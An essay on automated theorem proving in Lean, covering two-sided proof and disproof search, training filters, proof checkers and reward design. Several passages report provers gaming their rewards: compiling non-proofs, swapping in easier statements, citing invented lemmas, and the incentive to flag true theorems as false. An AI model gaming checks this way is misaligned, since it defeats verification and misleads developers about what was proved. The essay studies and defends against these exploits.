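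*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports a prover that learned to exploit its reward by producing code that compiled but did not prove the problem. The developers sorted these exploits into nine patterns and responded with a program that parses the original problem and the finished proof and checks that they are consistent.

A prover can also replace the formal statement with a simpler one while reasoning at length, and prove that instead. Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens in their system, which trains two models against each other. One model combines pairs of ordinary-language problems into harder ones, and the other, a prover, tries to prove the Lean translations. Without a penalty for altering statements, the share of statements that the prover altered in at least one of its 16 attempts rose from 42.94% to 74.11% over five rounds of measurement. With the penalty, it stayed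 below 40%.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Wang and colleagues removed the penalty from both models at once, so the two versions of the prover may have faced different problems. They also didn't separate true statements from false ones, so the rates don't show how much of the rewriting was a response to statements with no proof. Still, a rise of 31 percentage points in a few rounds is hard to explain without the reward.

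They keep the penalty mild because they worry that a ban would also suppress the prover's useful self-correction. A proof of the original statement earns a reward of 1, and a proof of an altered statement earns 0.5. Suppose a group of 16 attempts contains one proof of each kind and 14 failures. The proof of the original statement then has an advantage of about 3.44 and the other proof about 1.54, so training favors the first but still reinforces the second.

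On a false statement, the penalty may have no effect, because no unaltered proof exists to outscore an altered one. If one of 16 attempts is an altered proof, it earns 0.5 and the 15 failures earn 0. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the reward's scale, so the altered proof's advantage is again 3.87. Whether this happened depends on how Wang and colleagues counted altered proofs. They leave out statements with a pass rate of 0, so if an altered proof counted as a failure, the whole group would drop out. When they tested the trained prover on benchmarks, they did count altered proofs as failures.

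Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, found related behavior in a system that searches for proofs without further training. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus uses Gemini models to write and revise partial Lean proofs, and its most capable version solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. The researchers examined the best-rated partial proofs for a random sample of its failures. The agent had often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved helper lemma that restated the target in slightly different words, despite instructions not to. For several problems, it also relied on unproved lemmas that it described as established results from the literature, but the researchers found that these results were invented.

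These were open problems, and none was known to be false, so the analysis doesn't show how the agent behaves when no proof exists. The selection pressure also differed, because other language models ranked the partial proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty. A lemma that sounds like a known theorem can rank well on those criteria. None of these partial proofs counted as a solution, because Lean still reported the gaps.

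### Guards that leave no correct answer

A checker can catch unfinished proofs by rejecting any that depend on axioms other than Lean's three standard ones. According to Lean's reference manual, one command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. A `sorry` appears in that list as an extra axiom, so a gap in a helper lemma shows up even if the main proof looks complete.

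*SafeVerify*, the tool that Moalla and colleagues used, also catches altered statements. It rechecks the declarations in the original and the submission with the kernel, then requires each original theorem to have a counterpart in the submission with the same name and type (a theorem's type is its statement). Definitions must match too, unless the original left them open. Its developers have prepared versions for checking published solutions by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and Seed-Prover.

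*Comparator*, from the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, does much the same job with more isolation. It compiles both files in a sandbox, which limits what a malicious file can do. It checks that everything the theorem's statement refers to is the same in both files, so a submission can't keep the wording but redefine a term. It then applies the axiom allow-list and replays the proof in Lean's kernel, and optionally in the independent checker nanoda. MathArena uses Comparator for its Lean benchmark of 41 research-level problems, on which GPT-5.5 scored 17.1% in May 2026.

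These tools make cheating much harder, but they can't make a false statement provable. A correct disproof fails the comparison because it proves the negation, which is a different statement. SafeVerify would report a "theorem type mismatch", the same message it gives when a prover substitutes an easier theorem. Under a proof-only reward, an honest failure, a blocked exploit and a correct disproof all get the same score.

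Olšák (2026) raised this problem on the Lean community's chat forum in January, in *Checking disproofs with comparator*. He argued that if a challenge is false, a disproof should count as an official answer. Henrik Böving, one of Comparator's developers, replied that the organizer could write the challenge with a "not" in front. Another user objected that this doesn't always work. One reason is that the version with "not" in front demands a disproof at every one of the universe levels described earlier.

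Eric Wieser proposed a checker with three outcomes: a proof of the original statement, a proof of its negation, and anything else. Böving did not want to add options. He argued that Comparator should return yes or no, and that everyone should know exactly what the answer means. In his view, if people could customize the comparison, someone would eventually set up a trivial one and blame Lean for the result. He did not object to a separate tool under another name. That is a reasonable division of labor, but anyone who wants to reward disproofs then has to build that part of the checker or prepare the negated statements in advance.

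Comparator supports challenges in which the solver fills in a definition, so an organizer can use it to ask whether a conjecture is true or false. The organizer leaves the definition blank and asks for a proof that the conjecture is equivalent to whatever the solver puts there. If the solver writes "False", the proof of equivalence is a disproof. But the solver could also copy the conjecture into the blank, which makes the equivalence trivial. Comparator's documentation therefore requires another check, possibly by a person, on every filled-in definition. For a true-or-false question, a program could do this check by accepting only the literal words "True" and "False".

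### Dropping the statements that no one proves

Most developers deal with false statements by removing whatever the model can't prove. They estimate each statement's pass rate before or during training and keep the statements with intermediate rates. For *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, for example, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) made 8 attempts at each statement and kept the statements with 1 to 4 successes. Their training method also requires at least one success and one failure in every group of attempts. This avoids updates with zero advantages, but the computation used to generate the rejected attempts is still wasted.

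| Work | Basis for the filter | Removed as unproved | Removed as too easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 8 attempts | No successes | More than 4 successes |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 attempts | No successes | More than 8 successes |
| *Seed-Prover 1.5* | 4 runs of up to 8 rounds | No proof with any kind of prompt | More than 3 successes |
| He and colleagues | An earlier large-scale search | Not among about 10,000 statements known to be solvable | – |

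These filters save a lot of computation. Lin and colleagues found that more than 80% of sampled unsolved problems were incorrectly formalized. If that holds for a given dataset, most of the statements the filter removes are defective. A developer with millions of statements can also accept losing some good ones.

But the filters also remove true theorems. If the prover can prove a theorem once in 100 attempts, the chance that 8 independent attempts all fail is 0.99⁸, or about 92%, and with 16 attempts it is still 85%. The filter will usually discard this theorem, although one success in a group of 16 would have given a large advantage of 3.87. In a made-up set of 1,000 statements, 200 are false and the prover can prove 500 of the 800 true ones. The filter removes the other 500, including 300 true statements. Those 300 are the hardest true statements in the set, and a stronger prover would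 need them later.

The result of filtering also depends on the prover. Ji and colleagues drew problems from the same source for two base models, and filtering left about 3,800 statements for one and about 1,700 for the other. A statement's truth doesn't depend on which model attempts it, so these filters measure difficulty for one model at one time.

Some developers soften the cutoff. Seed-Prover 1.5 keeps a statement in its training set if the prover can't prove it directly but succeeds when given a summary of its earlier failures. When a problem is too hard to prove in a single pass, the original Seed-Prover generates easier variants and trains on those. Both methods help with some hard theorems, but neither identifies false statements, and an easier variant of a false statement may also be false.

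The problem is more acute for Wang and colleagues, because they also reward the model that composes the statements. If the prover never alters a statement, the composer's reward is 1 − p, where p is the prover's pass rate, except that the reward is 0 when p is 0. A statement proved in one of 16 attempts therefore gets 15/16, almost the maximum. The composer does best with statements the prover can only just prove, and it gets the same zero reward for a false statement as for a true one that is too hard for the prover.

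Filtering also works badly when the checker has loopholes. If 2 of 16 attempts at a false statement pass through a loophole, the statement has a pass rate of 1/8, and every filter in the table that counts attempts would keep it as a hard but solvable problem. The false statements that remain after filtering are those the prover has already found an exploit for, so strict checking has to come before the filter.

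Even with a perfect checker, filtering produces a training set in which every statement has a proof. Seed-Prover 1.5's success rate in training rose from about 50% to nearly 90% on such a set, but that is little evidence of how well it handles statements that might be false. A prover trained this way gets no practice at recognizing false statements, and its developers still don't know whether each discarded statement was false or only hard.

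## How do provers search for a proof and a disproof together?

The direct way to tell a false statement from a hard one is to give the prover both the statement and its negation and see which it can prove. DeepSeek-Prover did this in 2024. Later systems differ mainly in when they start looking for a disproof and whether they also try to disprove the intermediate lemmas of a longer proof.

### DeepSeek-Prover's procedure

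For each formal statement P, the method of Xin and colleagues amounts to these steps:

1. Write the negation of P as a separate theorem.
2. Start two searches at the same time, one for a proof of P and one for a proof of its negation.
3. Stop both searches as soon as Lean accepts a proof in either one.
4. If both searches reach k attempts without success, leave P undecided.
5. Add each accepted proof to the training data, whether it proves P or the negation.

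Each round of expert iteration repeats this procedure and the translation of problems into Lean, and the developers stop when another round no longer helps.

Step 5 needs no special mechanism, because a disproof is an ordinary proof of the negated statement. Even a badly mistranslated problem can therefore supply a correct theorem and proof for training.

It is unknown how much the second search helped, because none of Xin and colleagues' ablations (experiments that change one part of a system at a time) turns the negation search off. They therefore don't show how much computation it saved or whether training on disproofs made the model a better prover. The ablations cover the source of the training statements, their quality grades, the amount of data and the number of rounds. Over successive rounds, the score on the miniF2F test problems rose from 34.0% to 46.3%, with 128 attempts per problem.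 The paper also doesn't report how many of its 8 million proofs are disproofs.

The benchmark scores are now only of historical interest. Chung, Cai and colleagues (2026) report in *Goedel-Architect* that their system solved 242 of the 244 miniF2F test problems in one run each, and the other two with extra runs and a proof in ordinary language as a guide. Moalla and colleagues leave miniF2F out of their evaluation because current models solve nearly all of it. Benchmarks like miniF2F are also a poor test of two-sided search, since their statements are supposed to be true.

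### What the second search costs

Looking for a disproof takes computation that could have gone into looking for a proof. A made-up example shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose that 20% of the statements are false, that the limit k is 64 attempts per search, and that the prover proves every true statement on attempt 10 and disproves every false one on attempt 5.

A proof-only search spends 10 attempts on a true statement and all 64 on a false one. A two-sided search makes two attempts in each round, so it spends 20 on a true statement and 10 on a false one. The averages are:

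Proof only: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 64 = 20.8 attempts

Two-sided: 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 18 attempts

The two-sided search saves about 13%. That is a modest gain, because the large saving on false statements has to pay for doubling the cost of every true one. (Fixed attempt numbers are unrealistic, but the averages hardly change if each proof attempt has an independent 1-in-10 chance of success and each disproof attempt a 1-in-5 chance.)

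In general, let f be the share of false statements, t the number of attempts a proof takes and d the number a disproof takes. The two-sided search is cheaper when

f(k − 2d) > (1 − f)t

The left side is what it saves on false statements, and the right side is what it adds on true ones. With the other numbers held fixed, the saving disappears if any one of these happens:

- The share of false statements falls to 15.6%.
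- The limit falls to 50 attempts.
- Disproofs take 12 attempts instead of 5.
- Proofs take 13.5 attempts instead of 10.

On a carefully checked set with almost no false statements, the two-sided search takes nearly twice as much computation. But with a search limit in the thousands, it is worthwhile even if only a small share of the statements are false.

Undecided statements reduce the saving from two-sided search, because each one uses 128 attempts instead of the 64 in a proof-only search. If the prover fails on some of the true statements, the saving disappears once those failures reach about 5% of the whole set. At 10%, proof-only search averages 26.2 attempts and two-sided search averages 28.8. A weak prover working on hard problems will leave far more than 10% undecided.

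The proof and disproof searches can run at different times or with different budgets. The table compares four schedules on the original example. The averages leave out undecided statements.

| Schedule | True statement | False statement | Average | Undecided statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 64 proof attempts, no disproof | 10 | 64, with no result | 20.8 | 64 |
| Both searches in parallel | 20 | 10 | 18 | 128 |
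| Up to 64 proof attempts, then disproof | 10 | 69 | 21.8 | 128 |
| Up to 8 disproof attempts, then proof | 18 | 5 | 15.4 | 72 |

The last schedule does best here because the example assumes that disproofs are quick. A false statement that needed 9 disproof attempts would use 72 attempts under that schedule and remain undecided. Still, a small fixed budget for disproof limits the loss on hard statements, and many false statements have easy counterexamples.

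The parallel search has two advantages that a count of attempts leaves out. First, a developer with enough spare hardware to run both sides at once waits 9 rounds on average in this example, compared with 20.8 for proof-only search. Second, the parallel search returns a disproof for every false statement, where a proof-only search returns nothing. A developer who wants to repair bad translations may want those disproofs even when the search takes more attempts in total.

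### Testing before proving

Ordinary software can first test a statement on small cases, usually in seconds. This takes less computation than using a neural network to discover that the statement fails when b = 0.

In Lean, the library Plausible does this by random testing. It generates values for the variables, checks whether they meet the hypotheses, and evaluates the conclusion. When it finds a case that fails, it tries to shrink the values to a simpler counterexample. A typical use looks like this:

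```lean
example (m n : ℕ) : m - n + n = m := by
  plausible
```

The claim is false because subtraction in the natural numbers stops at 0. With m = 0 and n = 1, the left side is 1. Plausible should find a case like this almost immediately, since about half of random pairs have n larger than m.

Random testing works only if Lean can generate the values and compute whether the claim holds for them. This rules out the earlier division theorem as written, because Lean has no general procedure for deciding whether two real numbers are equal. A developer can test the same formula on rational numbers, and a counterexample there also disproves the version for real numbers. Narrow hypotheses are harder to deal with. If a theorem assumes that x, y and z satisfy two equations, nearly every random triple fails the assumption and so can't be a counterexample. If Plausible finds no counterexample, the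 statement is still undecided.

Isabelle, another proof assistant, has a tool called Nitpick that searches more systematically. It limits each type to a small number of elements and translates the hypotheses and the negated conclusion into a logic problem for a solver. Any solution describes a small structure in which the hypotheses hold and the conclusion fails.

The claim that multiplication commutes in every group is false, and the smallest counterexample is a group with six elements. There are about 10²⁸ ways to fill in a six-by-six multiplication table, and only 120 of them describe a noncommutative group, so random sampling would practically never find one. A solver uses the group axioms to rule out huge numbers of tables at once. This approach works less well for infinite structures. Nitpick has to approximate the natural numbers with a finite subset, and it labels a counterexample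 as potentially spurious when the approximation may have produced it.

Language models can also write their own tests. Moalla and colleagues tell their agent that computing small cases is a legitimate part of proving. The agent can then choose cases that suit the problem, which a general-purpose random tester can't do. It may also use a fast evaluation method that their checker would reject in a finished proof, since it only needs a candidate at this stage.

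The calculations can be approximate. Tsoukalas and colleagues describe an open problem from Ben Green's list, which is whether two spaces of functions are the same. Their agent could not immediately settle the intended version. A search using floating-point arithmetic, which rounds its results, then suggested a counterexample involving the cyclic group of order 3. The researchers wrote a Lean statement that this example refutes the conjecture, and the agent proved the statement.

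Testing statements first can also remove the advantage of a two-sided neural search. Suppose a tester finds half of the false statements in the original example using negligible compute. A proof-only search on the rest then averages 14.4 attempts per original statement, while a two-sided search averages 17. The false statements that pass the tests are probably also harder to disprove than those that fail, which would widen the gap. This is a good reason to run the tests first and to be more selective about using the two-sided search.

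### When to start the neural search

DeepSeek-Prover starts both searches at once. *HERMES* (2025) describes a system that does the same to check a language model's reasoning as it works. The system translates a reasoning step into Lean, tries to prove the step and its negation in parallel, and returns the result to the model. More attempts improved performance but required more computation. Parallel search suits this use because the model can't continue until it has the result, so waiting time matters more than the total number of attempts.

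Lin and colleagues try to disprove a statement only after attempts to prove it fail. This avoids disproof searches for easy true statements and leaves a set with a larger share of false ones. In the earlier made-up set of 1,000 statements, 200 are false and the prover proves 500 of the others, so false statements make up 20% of the whole set but 40% of the unproved half. However, the prover uses its full proof budget on every false statement before trying to disprove it.

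For the new statements that they generate as training problems, Lin and colleagues use a method that takes less compute to decide whether to keep a statement or its negation. A general-purpose language model, Qwen3-32B, classifies each statement as correct or incorrect four times. If it classifies the statement as incorrect at least three times, they discard the statement and add its negation to the training set. They report that the model often answers without a long chain of reasoning, so the four votes take little compute. They accept that this method discards some valid statements. When it does, the prover also wastes effort trying to prove the negation, which is false.

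For subgoals that they extract from failed proofs, they skip this vote and add both the subgoal and its negation to the training set. Except for the rare independent statement, exactly one of the two is provable, and the prover has to determine which.

A program outside the model makes all of these choices. Chung and colleagues classify DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2 as models that take in a theorem and write a complete proof. Such a model attempts a disproof only if it is given the negated theorem.

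Moalla and colleagues let the agent in their system, h1, choose whether to work on a proof or a disproof. It can switch at any time by renaming the theorem as a disproof and stating the negation. Neither side has a fixed share of the budget. An agent with good judgment would use almost none of its budget on disproving true statements and move quickly to a counterexample when it saw one.

However, the instructions make it hard to switch from proving to disproving. They require a concrete counterexample or a rigorous argument, but they also tell the agent that computation is effectively unlimited, that it must never give up, and that it should treat every target as solvable. This persistence makes sense for open problems, where a model might otherwise quit after an hour. Some of h1's accepted attempts took up to 95 hours. But if a statement is false and has no obvious counterexample, the instructions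 could keep the agent looking for a proof for a very long time.

The agent does switch from proving to disproving in practice. In a run on 236 problems marked as open in the Formal Conjectures repository, it found short disproofs of several formal statements, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture that was missing a hypothesis. These disproofs don't show how often the agent kept trying to prove a false statement.

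### False lemmas inside a longer proof

Recent provers usually break a hard theorem into lemmas, and the lemmas can be false even if the theorem is true. A prover wastes any attempts to prove a false lemma, and it may also spend a long time on other lemmas that depend on the false one before discovering that the plan can't work.

In AlphaProof Nexus, the Gemini model that writes the partial proofs can send the gaps in them to AlphaProof as separate subgoals. AlphaProof returns one of three results:

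- If it finds a proof, the system inserts the proof into the partial proof.
- If it finds a disproof, the disproof goes into the Gemini model's prompt. The model then knows that it has to change or drop the lemma.
- If it finds neither, a failure message goes into the prompt. The lemma may be false, or it may only need smaller steps.

Tsoukalas and colleagues show the third case in their example run on Erdős 125. This problem is about the set of sums a + b, where a has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and b has only those digits in base 4. The question is whether the set has positive lower density, which roughly means that it keeps covering at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers as the range grows. AlphaProof proved three subgoals and failed on the fourth, which contained most of the difficulty. The Gemini model judged that subgoal too large and split it up, which would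 have been pointless if AlphaProof had disproved it. After further edits, AlphaProof proved everything that remained.

The agent also has to choose a side at the top level of this problem. It fills in "True" or "False" in the Lean file and must prove that this answer is equivalent to the claim that the density is positive. In the paper's illustration, one stored partial proof uses "True" and another uses "False", which was the correct answer, so the search explores both sides without a separate negated theorem.

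A session of the Gemini model allows at most 5 calls to AlphaProof, and each subgoal typically gets 400 steps of tree search plus a time limit. The developers set these limits so that an impossible subgoal can't hold up everything else. The full version of AlphaProof Nexus also stores proved and disproved subgoals in a shared cache. If another copy of the agent later proposes exactly the same subgoal, it gets the stored result. The agent's instructions tell it to remove irrelevant hypotheses before calling AlphaProof, but removing one that was needed can make a true subgoal false. If the agent restores that hypothesis, the subgoal counts as new because the cache matches hypotheses too.

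The form of the negation also matters more for subgoals. In a proof by contradiction, the hypotheses are supposed to contradict each other, so a prover that negated only the conclusion would report a valid subgoal as disproved, a mistake the closed negation avoids.

It is unclear how much the disproofs help AlphaProof Nexus. On six Erdős problems, Tsoukalas and colleagues compared their basic agent with a version that could also call AlphaProof. The two performed about equally on four problems, and the version with AlphaProof was more efficient on the other two. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of AlphaProof's disproofs from that of its proofs, and most of the benefit may come from the proofs.

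Goedel-Architect gives a better idea of how often lemmas are false. It first writes a blueprint, a network of definitions and lemmas leading to the main theorem. Separate provers then work on the lemmas in parallel, each seeing only the earlier results its lemma may use. A prover that finds a counterexample can submit a proof of the lemma's negation. The system records the counterexample, an explanation and a suggested repair, and another model uses them to revise the blueprint. The provers disproved at least one lemma on 292 of the 672 PutnamBench problems (43%), usually over several revisions.

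One of these problems, from the 1971 Putnam competition, led to a lemma that every non-decreasing function f on the natural numbers with f(mn) = f(m)f(n) has the form f(n) = nᵏ. The prover disproved it with the function that is always 0, since nᵏ is 1 at n = 1. The next blueprint added the hypothesis f(1) = 1, but the lemma may still be false. If it also covers n = 0, the function with f(0) = 0 and f(n) = 1 everywhere else is a counterexample, because Lean defines 0⁰ as 1. A repaired lemma needs checking again because a disproof identifies only one failure.

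Another lemma was false because it assumed the wrong order for binary digits. In the lemma, doubling a number adds a 0 to the end of its list of digits, but Lean's library lists the last digit first, so 5 is [1, 0, 1] and 10 is [0, 1, 0, 1], with the new 0 at the front. The prover disproved the lemma at n = 5. The revision corrected it, made the same correction to a lemma about multiplying by four, and removed a chain of other lemmas that depended on the wrong order.

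When a prover can neither prove nor disprove a lemma, it has to report either that the statement is wrong or that the proof is too hard. The first report leads to a changed statement and the second to smaller lemmas. Lean hasn't confirmed either report, so the prover may be mistaken. A mistaken report can waste a revision, but it can't produce a false theorem, because Lean still checks the finished proof.

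Some systems rely on such judgments throughout. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) describes a run in which a "Math check" found that a helper lemma was false because it lacked a hypothesis, and a planning agent then rewrote the lemma. In *LEVER*, Jain, Yao and colleagues (2026) let their agent end work on a subgoal by reporting it as false with only an informal reason. They left out formal disproofs because they wanted to keep the system simple and because searching for a disproof can become a long project of its own.

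This trade-off is sensible when the prover has other ways to reach the theorem, because dropping a true subgoal then does little harm. On 80 fairly hard PutnamBench problems, LEVER solved 96.3% within $3 per problem, compared with 80.0% for an agent that worked in a single conversation with the same model. These results show that a prover can do well on true theorems without formally disproving lemmas.

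Results from h1 suggest the same. Using the same model as Goedel-Architect, h1 solved 598 PutnamBench problems at an estimated $1.08 each, compared with 597 at $1.47 for Goedel-Architect with four runs and guidance in ordinary language. h1 has no separate stage for disproving lemmas, although its agent can test them. The systems differ in too many other ways for these scores to measure the value of disproof. An informal verdict is also much less useful for the user's original statement than for a lemma, because the prover can't replace that statement with an easier one. If the agent wrongly calls it false, the user may discard a true theorem, and only a disproof that Lean accepts rules out that mistake.

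## How can training reward a disproof?

A two-sided search can find disproofs, but a prover gets better at finding them only if its training rewards them. Developers can do this in three ways. They can assign each attempt a side, to prove or to disprove, and reward any proof or disproof that Lean accepts. They can let the model choose the side and apply the same reward. Or they can reward the model for reporting that a statement is false, without requiring a proof. This last option takes the least computation, but it is also by far the easiest for a model to exploit.

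### Assigning a side to each attempt

AlphaProof's training randomly assigns the system to prove or disprove a statement. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) announced that the system had trained by "proving or disproving millions of problems". According to the supplement to the later paper by Hubert and colleagues, a program called the matchmaker picks each statement and assigns a disproof in 50% of attempts.

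Before an attempt to disprove a statement, a custom tactic moves all the local hypotheses back into the goal and negates the result. The search then treats this closed negation like any other goal. The reward is −1 per tactic for both proofs and disproofs. Successful proofs and disproofs go into the same store of examples, which supplies 90% of the training data at this stage, and human-written Mathlib proofs supply the rest.

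Under this scheme, the network can't favor "false" because a random draw decides whether its goal is the statement or its negation, and the network only searches for a proof of the goal it receives. An attempt to disprove a true statement fails and wastes some computation, but the network doesn't learn from failed attempts, so they don't reinforce bad behavior.

The price is that about half of all attempts have a goal with no proof. A false statement with an obvious counterexample waits two attempts on average for its first disproof attempt, and about 1 in 256 such statements will get eight proof attempts in a row. After eight attempts without success, the matchmaker lowers a statement's priority. It uses these weights:

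| Status | When it applies | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting | Fewer than 8 attempts so far, or a recent mix of successes and failures | 1.0 |
| Undecided | Still no success after 8 attempts | 0.1 |
| Fully proved | 12 successful proofs in a row | 0.001 |
| Disproved | An accepted disproof | 0.0 |

Suppose that out of a million statements, 100,000 are interesting, 300,000 undecided, 400,000 fully proved and 200,000 disproved. If the weights are relative chances of selection, which is the natural reading, the interesting statements get 76.7% of the attempts, the undecided ones 23.0%, the fully proved ones 0.3% and the disproved ones none.

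Undecided statements also get longer searches. An attempt starts with a budget of 250 simulations, each of which extends the search tree. The budget grows by 17% for every recent failure, up to a cap of 16,000, which takes 27 failures to reach. A false statement whose counterexample is hard to find therefore gets fewer attempts than an interesting one, but each attempt searches further.

Hubert and colleagues state that the matchmaker does not retry a disproved statement. The effect on the training data has to be inferred. A true statement must supply at least 12 proofs before it counts as fully proved, while a false one supplies only one disproof, or a few if several machines are working on it. If 20% of the statements are false and the prover settles each statement with the minimum number of successes, only about 2% of the successes are disproofs. Even if half of the statements are false,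 the share is about 8%. So the weights probably keep easy disproofs from dominating the training data. They also prevent the prover from looking for a shorter disproof of the same statement, although its reward favors short arguments.

The matchmaker must also record proof and disproof attempts differently in some way. If a failed disproof broke a run of successful proofs, a true statement would need 12 proof assignments in a row to count as fully proved, a 1 in 4,096 chance.

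AlphaProof became good at disproving statements, at least on some problems. For each 2024 IMO problem that asked for an answer, a Gemini model proposed 500 candidates. Searching for at most ten minutes per candidate, AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6, the hardest in the competition. No version of AlphaProof trained only on proofs was tested this way, so these figures don't show how much of the skill came from rewarding disproofs.

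The developers of DeepSeek-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2 also assign each attempt either the statement or its negation, by treating the negation as a separate theorem. Under GRPO, a statement and its negation would form two groups of attempts. A sound checker can accept proofs in only one group. The other wastes computation, but the model learns nothing wrong from it.

### Letting the model choose

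A model that chooses whether to prove or disprove a statement can learn to recognize statements that look false, which random assignment doesn't teach. Suppose the reward is 1 for an accepted proof or disproof. When an attempt succeeds, training reinforces all of it, including the initial decision to look for a counterexample. A prover with good judgment would then waste far fewer than half of its attempts on the wrong side. The agent in h1 already has this choice when it runs, as described earlier.

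But the reward doesn't favor the side that is more likely to be right. It favors the side that is more likely to pay. Let q be the chance that a statement of a certain kind is false, s the prover's chance of proving such a statement if it is true, and d its chance of disproving it if it is false. An attempt at a proof earns (1 − q)s on average, and an attempt at a disproof earns qd. Disproof pays better when

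qd > (1 − q)s

Suppose 20% of statements of a certain kind are false, the true ones are hard to prove (s = 0.1), and the false ones have counterexamples that are easy to find (d = 0.9). A proof attempt earns an average reward of 0.08 and a disproof attempt earns 0.18, so the prover does best by always attempting a disproof, even though 80% of the statements are true.

The prover won't label any true theorem false, because Lean will reject the attempted disproofs. But it will stop practicing proofs of hard theorems, so its chance of proving them will stay at 0.1 while its disproofs get better, which strengthens its preference for disproving.

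One remedy is to give disproofs a smaller reward. In this example, any disproof reward below 0.44 would make proof attempts the better choice on average. Under GRPO, however, a smaller reward has no effect. All the attempts in a group concern the same statement, so a sound checker accepts only proofs or only disproofs within it. Every success in the group therefore gets the same reward, and dividing by the standard deviation gives a disproof rewarded with 0.1 the same advantage as one rewarded with 1. Developers would have to scale down the advantages of disproofs afterward, use a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, or reserve a minimum share of attempts for proving and for disproving. They could also let the model switch between the two during an attempt, as h1's agent can. The model can then look briefly for a counterexample and, if it finds none, still earn the reward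 with a proof.

In Harmonic's prover, which solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, the search program chooses whether to prove or disprove a goal. Every state with a single goal has an extra move that leads to the negation of that goal (*Aristotle*, 2025). The search can use part of its budget on the negation, both to disprove the original statement and to abandon branches that can't work.

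Harmonic then trains two functions of the same model on the results. The policy, which suggests tactics, learns from the proofs that remain after trivial ones are filtered out. The value function, which steers the search, learns from proved states and from nearby states that the search either disproved or failed to prove after significant effort. A disproof therefore also helps train the value function to avoid states that can't be proved. The unproved states are less reliable examples, since some are presumably true but hard, and the value function may learn to steer away from similar goals. AlphaProof avoids this risk by discarding failed attempts, but it also loses any useful information in them.

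### Paying for "this is false" without a proof

Formal disproofs can take a long time to write, so a developer might accept less. Suppose the model can end an attempt by flagging the statement as false, with no proof. A proof pays 1, a flag pays b, and a failed attempt pays 0. If the prover's chance of finding a proof is p, an attempt earns p on average, so flagging pays better whenever

b > p

This comparison doesn't depend on whether the statement is false. If b is 0.1, the prover gains by flagging every true theorem it can prove less than one time in ten. It would learn most from proving these theorems, but it stops practicing on them once it flags them.

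A model can't exploit a reward for checked disproofs this way. If the statement is true and the system is sound, Lean never accepts a disproof, so the expected reward for attempting one is 0, however large the reward for success. This argument requires the model to prove the closed negation rather than the fixed-hypothesis form.

Training also needs a checker without loopholes. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes an open-source prover modeled on AlphaProof that produced 12 invalid proofs of problems in miniF2F's validation set. An interactive tool for running Lean accepted them because it did not use the kernel to check each step. Lean itself rejected the one shown in the paper. If training also rewarded disproofs, a prover could use a loophole like this to earn a reward on every statement, true or false, whether it tried to prove or disprove it.

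### How GRPO enlarges a small payment

The rule that flagging is worthwhile when b exceeds p understates the problem under GRPO. Suppose a group of 16 attempts at a hard true theorem contains eight flags worth 0.1 each and eight failed proofs. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.05, so each flag gets an advantage of +1 and each failed proof gets −1, the same as if each flag had earned the full reward.

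Groups where a proof succeeds push the other way, but only weakly. If one of the eight proof attempts succeeds, its advantage is 3.79, but each flag's advantage is only −0.05. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the advantage favors flags until p reaches about 0.2, twice the simple rule's threshold. At p = 0.1, where a flag and a proof attempt have the same average reward, a flag's average advantage is still about +0.36.

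*KARL* (2026) identifies the same effect in language models trained to admit when they don't know an answer. In a group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions, abstaining has a positive advantage whenever it earns a higher reward than a wrong answer. Too much abstention early in training can then become permanent, because once every attempt in a group abstains, the advantages are all zero and learning stops.

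Research on abstention is the closest available evidence on how models would use flags. Although "I don't know" and "this is false" are different claims, rewarding either one without checking it creates the same incentive.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer earned −λ, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining if the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). When the penalty was high, both training runs ended with the model abstaining on at least 99% of problems, including every problem it had solved eight times out of eight before training. With a milder penalty, the model abstained on 11% of the problems it had originally solved at most five times out of eight, and on 1% of the others. Training can therefore produce selective abstention, but the penalty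 has to be in the right range.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, saw a similar collapse when they trained a model to write code with the option of abstaining. The model ended up abstaining almost every time. They avoided this by training a second model to audit the answers and by adjusting the rewards for both models during training.

A theorem prover might be more vulnerable than these models. The model in the GSM8K experiment initially got about 70% of its answers right, whereas a prover fails most of its attempts at a hard theorem. Even a small reward for flags would be worth more than those attempts.

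### What partial credit for a flag would need

Unproved flags could still be useful, because a developer could send a flagged statement back to the translator or to a human reviewer before spending hours on a search. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) treats the reward for abstaining as the value of such a fallback, and as a setting that controls how often the model abstains. That works if the fallback is worth the same amount every time, but a reviewer who receives hundreds of flags on true theorems will soon stop reading them.

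Some researchers adjust the reward for abstaining to the difficulty of the question. With rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, a model should abstain when its chance of being right is below one half. *TIAR* (2026) replaces the 0 with 1 − 2p, where p is the share of attempts that succeed, so the reward for abstaining is −1 on a question the model always gets right and +1 on a question it always gets wrong. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that answer questions by searching for information, starts from 1 − p, then lowers the reward if the model has been abstaining too often and raises it if too rarely.

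These formulas make sense when the goal is to stop a model from inventing facts, since a question it never gets right is a good one to decline. They would be a mistake for a prover, because the pass rate is 0 both on a false statement and on a true theorem that is too hard. *TIAR*'s formula would therefore give the same reward for calling an unproved theorem false as for proving it. Correcting for too many refusals would limit how many statements the prover flags as false without making those flags more accurate.

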